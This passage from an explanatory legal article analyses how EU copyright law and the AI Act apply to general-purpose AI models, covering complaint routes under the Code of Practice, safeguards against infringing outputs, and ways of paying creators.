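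Szpunar thought Google could infringe the publisher's right through the chatbot's answers in two ways. It could access an article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or an answer could follow the article's wording so recognisably that users no longer needed the original. Anyone may repeat the facts an article reports. According to Rijo, Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license chatbots to reuse freely accessible articles, but thought the dolphin example probably did not infringe.

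The opinion also addresses the central question in Quintais's brief, whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. But Szpunar treats it as hypothetical, and on such questions he sometimes gives only a provisional view. The Court's press release does not list training abroad among his conclusions. If the judges follow his advice and reject the training questions, they will not need to decide this one. Szpunar concludes that the press publishers' right can apply to chatbot answers without breaching territoriality. He thus accepts, as Quintais does, that EU law must respect territoriality, but answering a user's question is a different act from training a model.

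The European Copyright Society, a group of academics from several countries, had already urged the Court to be cautious. In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), the Society calls the facts of the case murky and warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service while creators still lack control and a share of the revenue. Quintais's institute lists the comment on its website, but the Society's opinions represent the view of a majority of its members, so the comment does not establish what Quintais himself thinks.

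The judges began their deliberations after Szpunar delivered the opinion. No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Changing the rule

If the Court leaves the question open, the legislature could settle it. Preiss reports that Quintais suggested in June 2025 either deleting Recital 106 when the EU next simplifies the AI Act or having the Commission explain the recital's meaning in non-binding guidance. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 53 unchanged. Deleting the recital might not end the dispute, because Abbamonte's argument starts from Article 2, which is binding. A sentence in Article 53 stating where the duty applies would be clearer.

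The European Parliament has called for EU copyright rules to apply wherever the training took place. This is evidence of political support for the aim of Recital 106, but it does not refute Quintais's account of current law. The Parliament cannot change the law alone, since the Commission would have to propose legislation and the member states' governments would have to agree.

A binding article would remove Quintais's objection that a recital cannot create duties, but it would not resolve his practical doubts. Providers would still need to know which opt-outs applied to material from servers around the world, and he sees no clear sign that extending EU rules to foreign training would improve creators' pay.

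## Complaints, infringing outputs and what following the Code proves

A songwriter who suspects a signatory's crawler ignored an opt-out can complain to the company under Measure 1.5 of the Code or sue for infringement in a national court. Complaining to the AI Office is harder than Quintais's June brief suggests.

### Complaints to a signatory

Measure 1.5 commits signatories to name a contact point that rightsholders can reach electronically and to set up a complaints system. Affected rightsholders and their representatives can use the system, including collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many creators. A complaint must be precise, give enough supporting detail and allege that the signatory broke a commitment in the copyright chapter. The signatory must act on it in a diligent, non-arbitrary way and within a reasonable time, unless the complaint is manifestly unfounded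 or the signatory has already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder.

These grounds for complaint cover less than copyright law does. If a company's crawler took lyrics from a songwriter's website despite a robots.txt block, the songwriter can complain that the company broke its commitment on opt-outs. But if the company found the same lyrics in a dataset someone else compiled, it broke no commitment on crawling, so the songwriter has no grounds to complain about the copying under Measure 1.5, even if the copying infringed copyright.

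Even a justified complaint may achieve little. The measure sets no deadline in days and provides for no outside body to review the company's answer. It also does not commit the company to deleting the lyrics or paying for them.

Quintais has written little about this procedure. In the June brief, Quintais mentions complaint procedures only in passing and does not assess them.

### Complaints to the AI Office

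A footnote in the brief states that the AI Act does not allow private enforcement and that "individuals may only file complaints with the AI Office". Article 89 does not support the second claim. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, the right to complain belongs to downstream providers, meaning companies whose AI systems integrate an AI model. A newspaper that builds an archive chatbot on another company's model could complain about that company's copyright policy, but a songwriter without such a system could not.

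Quintais gave a better legal basis in the January article, which refers to the right to complain to a market surveillance authority and treats the AI Office as that authority for GPAI models. Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or organisation complain to the relevant authority about a breach of the Act. But the Commission applies it more narrowly. Its *AI Act complaints tool*, a form open to individuals and organisations, covers AI systems and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The Commission has a separate route for those articles, the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, published on 31 July 2026.

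The brief's statement therefore describes current practice too broadly. Quintais wrote it more than a year before that channel opened, and a songwriter could still argue for access based on the wording of Article 85. The AI Office can also investigate without a formal complaint, because Article 89 lets it monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow codes of practice.

Companies with the right to complain may be reluctant to use it. They must identify themselves, and they would often be complaining about a supplier they depend on. That supplier can access the file when it defends itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Only people with a professional connection to a provider, such as an engineer who knows that the company's crawlers ignore opt-outs, can report anonymously.

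### What each route can achieve

| Route | Who can use it | Grounds | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a signatory | Affected rightsholders and their representatives | Breach of the Code's copyright chapter | An answer and perhaps a change in practice |
| Complaint to the AI Office | Downstream providers | Breach of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act | An order to comply, removal of the model from the EU market, or a fine |
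| Suit in a national court | Rightsholders | Copyright infringement | An injunction, corrective measures or damages |

Only the court can order a company to compensate the songwriter. Quintais wrote in January that none of the money from fines under the AI Act "will line the pockets of copyright holders". He sees indirect benefits for them, because the Act may push companies towards licensing deals and a breach of it may help a rightsholder prove infringement.

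Quintais thinks injunctions could be the most serious threat to AI companies in the EU, whereas in the United States it may be statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the actual loss. An EU court might order a company to withdraw or even destroy an infringing model. It might also order "model disgorgement", the removal of improperly used data and its effects from a model. The company could retrain the model without that data or try to make the model "unlearn" it, but Quintais warns that developers have yet to build and test such methods properly. Any order would also have to be proportionate, so a court is unlikely to order the destruction of a model trained on millions of works just because one of them was a song whose writer had reserved the rights.

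### Preventing infringing outputs

Measure 1.4 covers a model's outputs, which can repeat parts of the training material that the model has memorised. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that memorised lyrics reproduced by a model are infringing copies. A German music collecting society brought the case, *GEMA v OpenAI*.

Signatories commit to technical safeguards against such outputs and to a ban on infringing uses in their terms. The commitment applies whether a signatory builds its own product on the model or supplies the model to another company. In the brief, Quintais lists techniques that the EUIPO found AI companies already using:

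- comparing outputs with protected works
- filtering outputs
- rewriting users' prompts
- editing the model or making it unlearn material

Quintais doubts that the AI Act requires model providers to address infringing outputs. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a copyright policy, and in theory that duty could extend to outputs. But most infringing outputs appear only after someone has built the model into a product. If another company runs that product, the model provider may not control what users see. The company running it has no duty under Article 53 and may be unable to change the model. In one of the brief's diagrams, Quintais therefore describes extending the duty to output moderation as "problematic unless vertically integrated", meaning unless one company provides both the model and the product.

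This is a good reason not to read Article 53 as requiring model providers to filter other companies' products. It is a weaker objection to safeguards against infringing outputs in general, because a provider can reduce memorisation during training, for example by removing duplicate copies of a work. The Munich ruling also strengthens the case for action by the provider, which could be directly liable if the model itself contains infringing copies. In January, Quintais thought the provider would face at most secondary liability, meaning responsibility for someone else's infringement, if infringement occurred only when a product was in use.

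### Freedom of expression

Quintais compares output filters with the systems that social media platforms use to block copyrighted music and videos, and warns of "potentially chilling effects" on freedom of expression. For example, a critic might ask a chatbot to quote four lines of a song in a review. EU law has exceptions for quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche, but a filter that only looks for matching text would block the lines anyway. It is unsettled how far those exceptions cover AI outputs, and in January Quintais called the question under-researched. He also asks how filters would work alongside the AI Act's separate requirement to mark content as AI-generated.

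Measure 1.5 of the Code lets rightsholders complain, but no measure lets users, such as critics, challenge a blocked output. By contrast, the 2019 Copyright Directive requires large content-sharing platforms to let users dispute the blocking of their uploads.

### How the final wording changed

Quintais was commenting on the third draft, which would have committed signatories to reasonable efforts to limit memorisation "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". The final text commits them to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content.

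The final commitment is stricter in that a signatory can no longer argue that its model infringes only occasionally. But it also gives companies more choice of method. The draft addressed memorisation inside the model, while the final text addresses the output, so a company can leave memorised lyrics in the model if a filter reliably keeps them from users. This could make Quintais's concern more pressing, since a filter is often cheaper than retraining.

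The measure covers only outputs that reproduce training content "in an infringing manner". Signatories therefore have no commitment to block a lawful quotation, which does not infringe, or a song that merely imitates a writer's style, which does not reproduce training content. But the Code does not require filters to recognise lawful uses, and a cautious company may block them to avoid complaints from rightsholders.

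The third draft exempted open-source models from the ban on infringing uses, while the final text requires their providers to warn users against such uses in the documentation, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*. COMMUNIA was satisfied that open-source providers still did not have to write a ban into their terms. They do have to adopt technical safeguards, which is difficult when anyone can download the model and remove a filter, so reducing memorisation may be their only lasting safeguard.

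### Why the Code carries limited legal weight

Quintais wrote in January that the AI Act "does not mix well with copyright law" because the Act is public law while copyright is mostly private law. Recitals 108 and 109 state that the Act does not affect copyright law, but Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, does not mention copyright. Quintais thinks this creates uncertainty, but he is clear that a breach of the Act is not automatically a copyright infringement.

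The Code belongs to the public side. Quintais describes it as meta-regulation, in which a public authority sets the goals and supervises the result but leaves others to work out the detailed rules. He takes the term from Lee Bygrave and Rebecca Schmidt, who call the AI Act's codes "embedded meta-regulation" and consider them "probably compulsory" as a stopgap until formal standards exist. That cannot mean that every company has to sign, because Article 53(4) offers three ways to show compliance, which Quintais ranks in this order:

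1. **A harmonised European standard:** A company that follows one benefits from a presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers.
2. **A code of practice:** This is the stopgap, and it brings no such presumption.
3. **Other adequate means:** In January, Quintais gave the example of OpenAI arguing to the Commission that its policies and its planned Media Manager, a tool for creators and content owners, were enough.

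Quintais places the third option in Article 53(3) and describes it as subject to the Commission's approval. It is in Article 53(4), and the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* refers to "assessment". Under this provision, a company that stays outside the Code does not have to wait for approval before it sells its model.

Peukert and Castets-Renard state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance even with the AI Act. They also make signatories responsible for checking the measures against the copyright law of each member state where the signatories copy works.

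### When a company ignores an agreed opt-out

In the brief, Quintais gives an example of how a breach of the Code could affect a copyright case. A provider's crawlers fail to follow a technical opt-out format that the Code specifies and the AI Office has approved. Suppose a photographer has used that format to reserve the rights in a picture, and one of the crawlers copies the picture in Germany anyway.

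The Commission could fine the provider under the AI Act only if it found that the provider had breached its copyright policy duty. The ignored opt-out would be evidence of that breach. Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself, because the Code is voluntary.

The photographer could separately sue for infringement. If a court found that the provider had failed to respect a valid opt-out under Article 4(3) of the Directive, the general TDM exception would not cover the copying. The provider would then have infringed copyright unless it had a licence or another exception applied.

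Quintais says only that a court "might" reason this way, and that caution is justified. The court would apply the Directive and would not be bound by the Code. But if AI companies and rightsholders had agreed on the opt-out's format, the provider would struggle to argue that the opt-out was inappropriate or unreadable. A provider that had never signed the Code could lose for the same reason.

In January, Quintais called this kind of effect "regulatory spill-over" and thought it could also help AI companies. He expected that a provider that met its duties under the AI Act would "probably be presumed" to meet the Directive's conditions on lawful access and opt-outs as well. The final Code makes that presumption less likely because its drafters left copyright law to the courts, which therefore have little reason to presume that a signatory's copying was lawful.

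The effect also depends on which commitment a company breaks. A company that gets round a paywall can lose the text and data mining exception, but failing to answer a complaint or to put its copyright policy in a single document does not make its copying unlawful.

### Does the Code reduce legal risk?

The Commission expects companies that sign the Code to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the law firm RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*.

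Veale and Quintais are less confident about this certainty, warning that omissions and misstatements in the final Code may put signatories at risk. The abstract of *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* does not link these faults to particular measures, or even to the copyright chapter. They also criticise the scope of the Act's rules on GPAI models, arguing that the treatment of non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning (training an existing model further) may create loopholes.

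*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) also cites their chapter when arguing that companies building recruitment tools on GPAI models still lack information they need to assess those tools.

The two positions are compatible, because a signatory may find it easier to deal with the AI Office and still face a copyright claim that the Code did not help it avoid.

### Paying creators

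Quintais thinks pay for authors and performers is probably the most important policy question about generative AI and copyright. He concludes in the brief that the existing rules are "unlikely to be fit for the purpose" of ensuring fair pay for creators.

Quintais cites mixed evidence on how much creators stand to lose. CISAC, which represents collecting societies, forecast that revenues would fall by 24% for music creators and 21% for audiovisual creators by 2030. In a survey of 10,000 designers by the online marketplace 99designs, 47% expected AI to increase their revenues and 33% expected it to reduce them. Both organisations have an interest in the subject, and neither the forecast nor the survey measures actual losses.

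Under existing law, the most obvious route to payment is the opt-out. A rightsholder who reserves a work can offer a licence for it, and the AI Act puts more pressure on companies to respect the reservation. In January, Quintais pointed to a "tsunami" of deals, including OpenAI's agreements with the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde* and Axel Springer. But these deals are with publishers, and authors may not share in the money or know about the agreements. Quintais describes Microsoft's agreement with the academic publisher Taylor & Francis as controversial, and cites an article reporting that authors had not known about it.

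The route also depends on AI companies recognising the opt-out. A photographer whose opt-out companies can ignore has little to bargain with.

Quintais identifies a more basic mismatch between the law, which regulates copying during training, and the concerns of many creators, who worry about competition from what the models produce. A company could license every song it trains on and still offer a service that takes work away from songwriters who never licensed anything.

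Some economists object to licensing for the opposite reason. Quintais cites Martens, who argues that paying for training data raises costs, limits the data available, reduces competition and slows innovation. If that is right, licensing could favour the largest AI companies, which can best afford it.

Quintais emphasizes collective licensing and collective bargaining most. A collecting society could license thousands of songs at once, so AI companies wouldn't have to negotiate with each writer. Creators could also bargain together for a share of what publishers and AI companies earn from their work. Both options could give individual creators more power than an opt-out alone, but AI companies would still have to be willing to negotiate.

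Quintais also examines two proposals that would require new legislation, statutory licensing and levies on AI outputs, but does not put forward a reform of his own. A statutory licence would let companies train on protected works in return for payment. Creators would get money without negotiating, but they could lose the power to refuse. A levy would charge companies for what their AI systems produce, so it would more directly target the competition creators fear. It could also apply to models trained outside the EU, because it would depend on where companies offer their services rather than where they copied the works.
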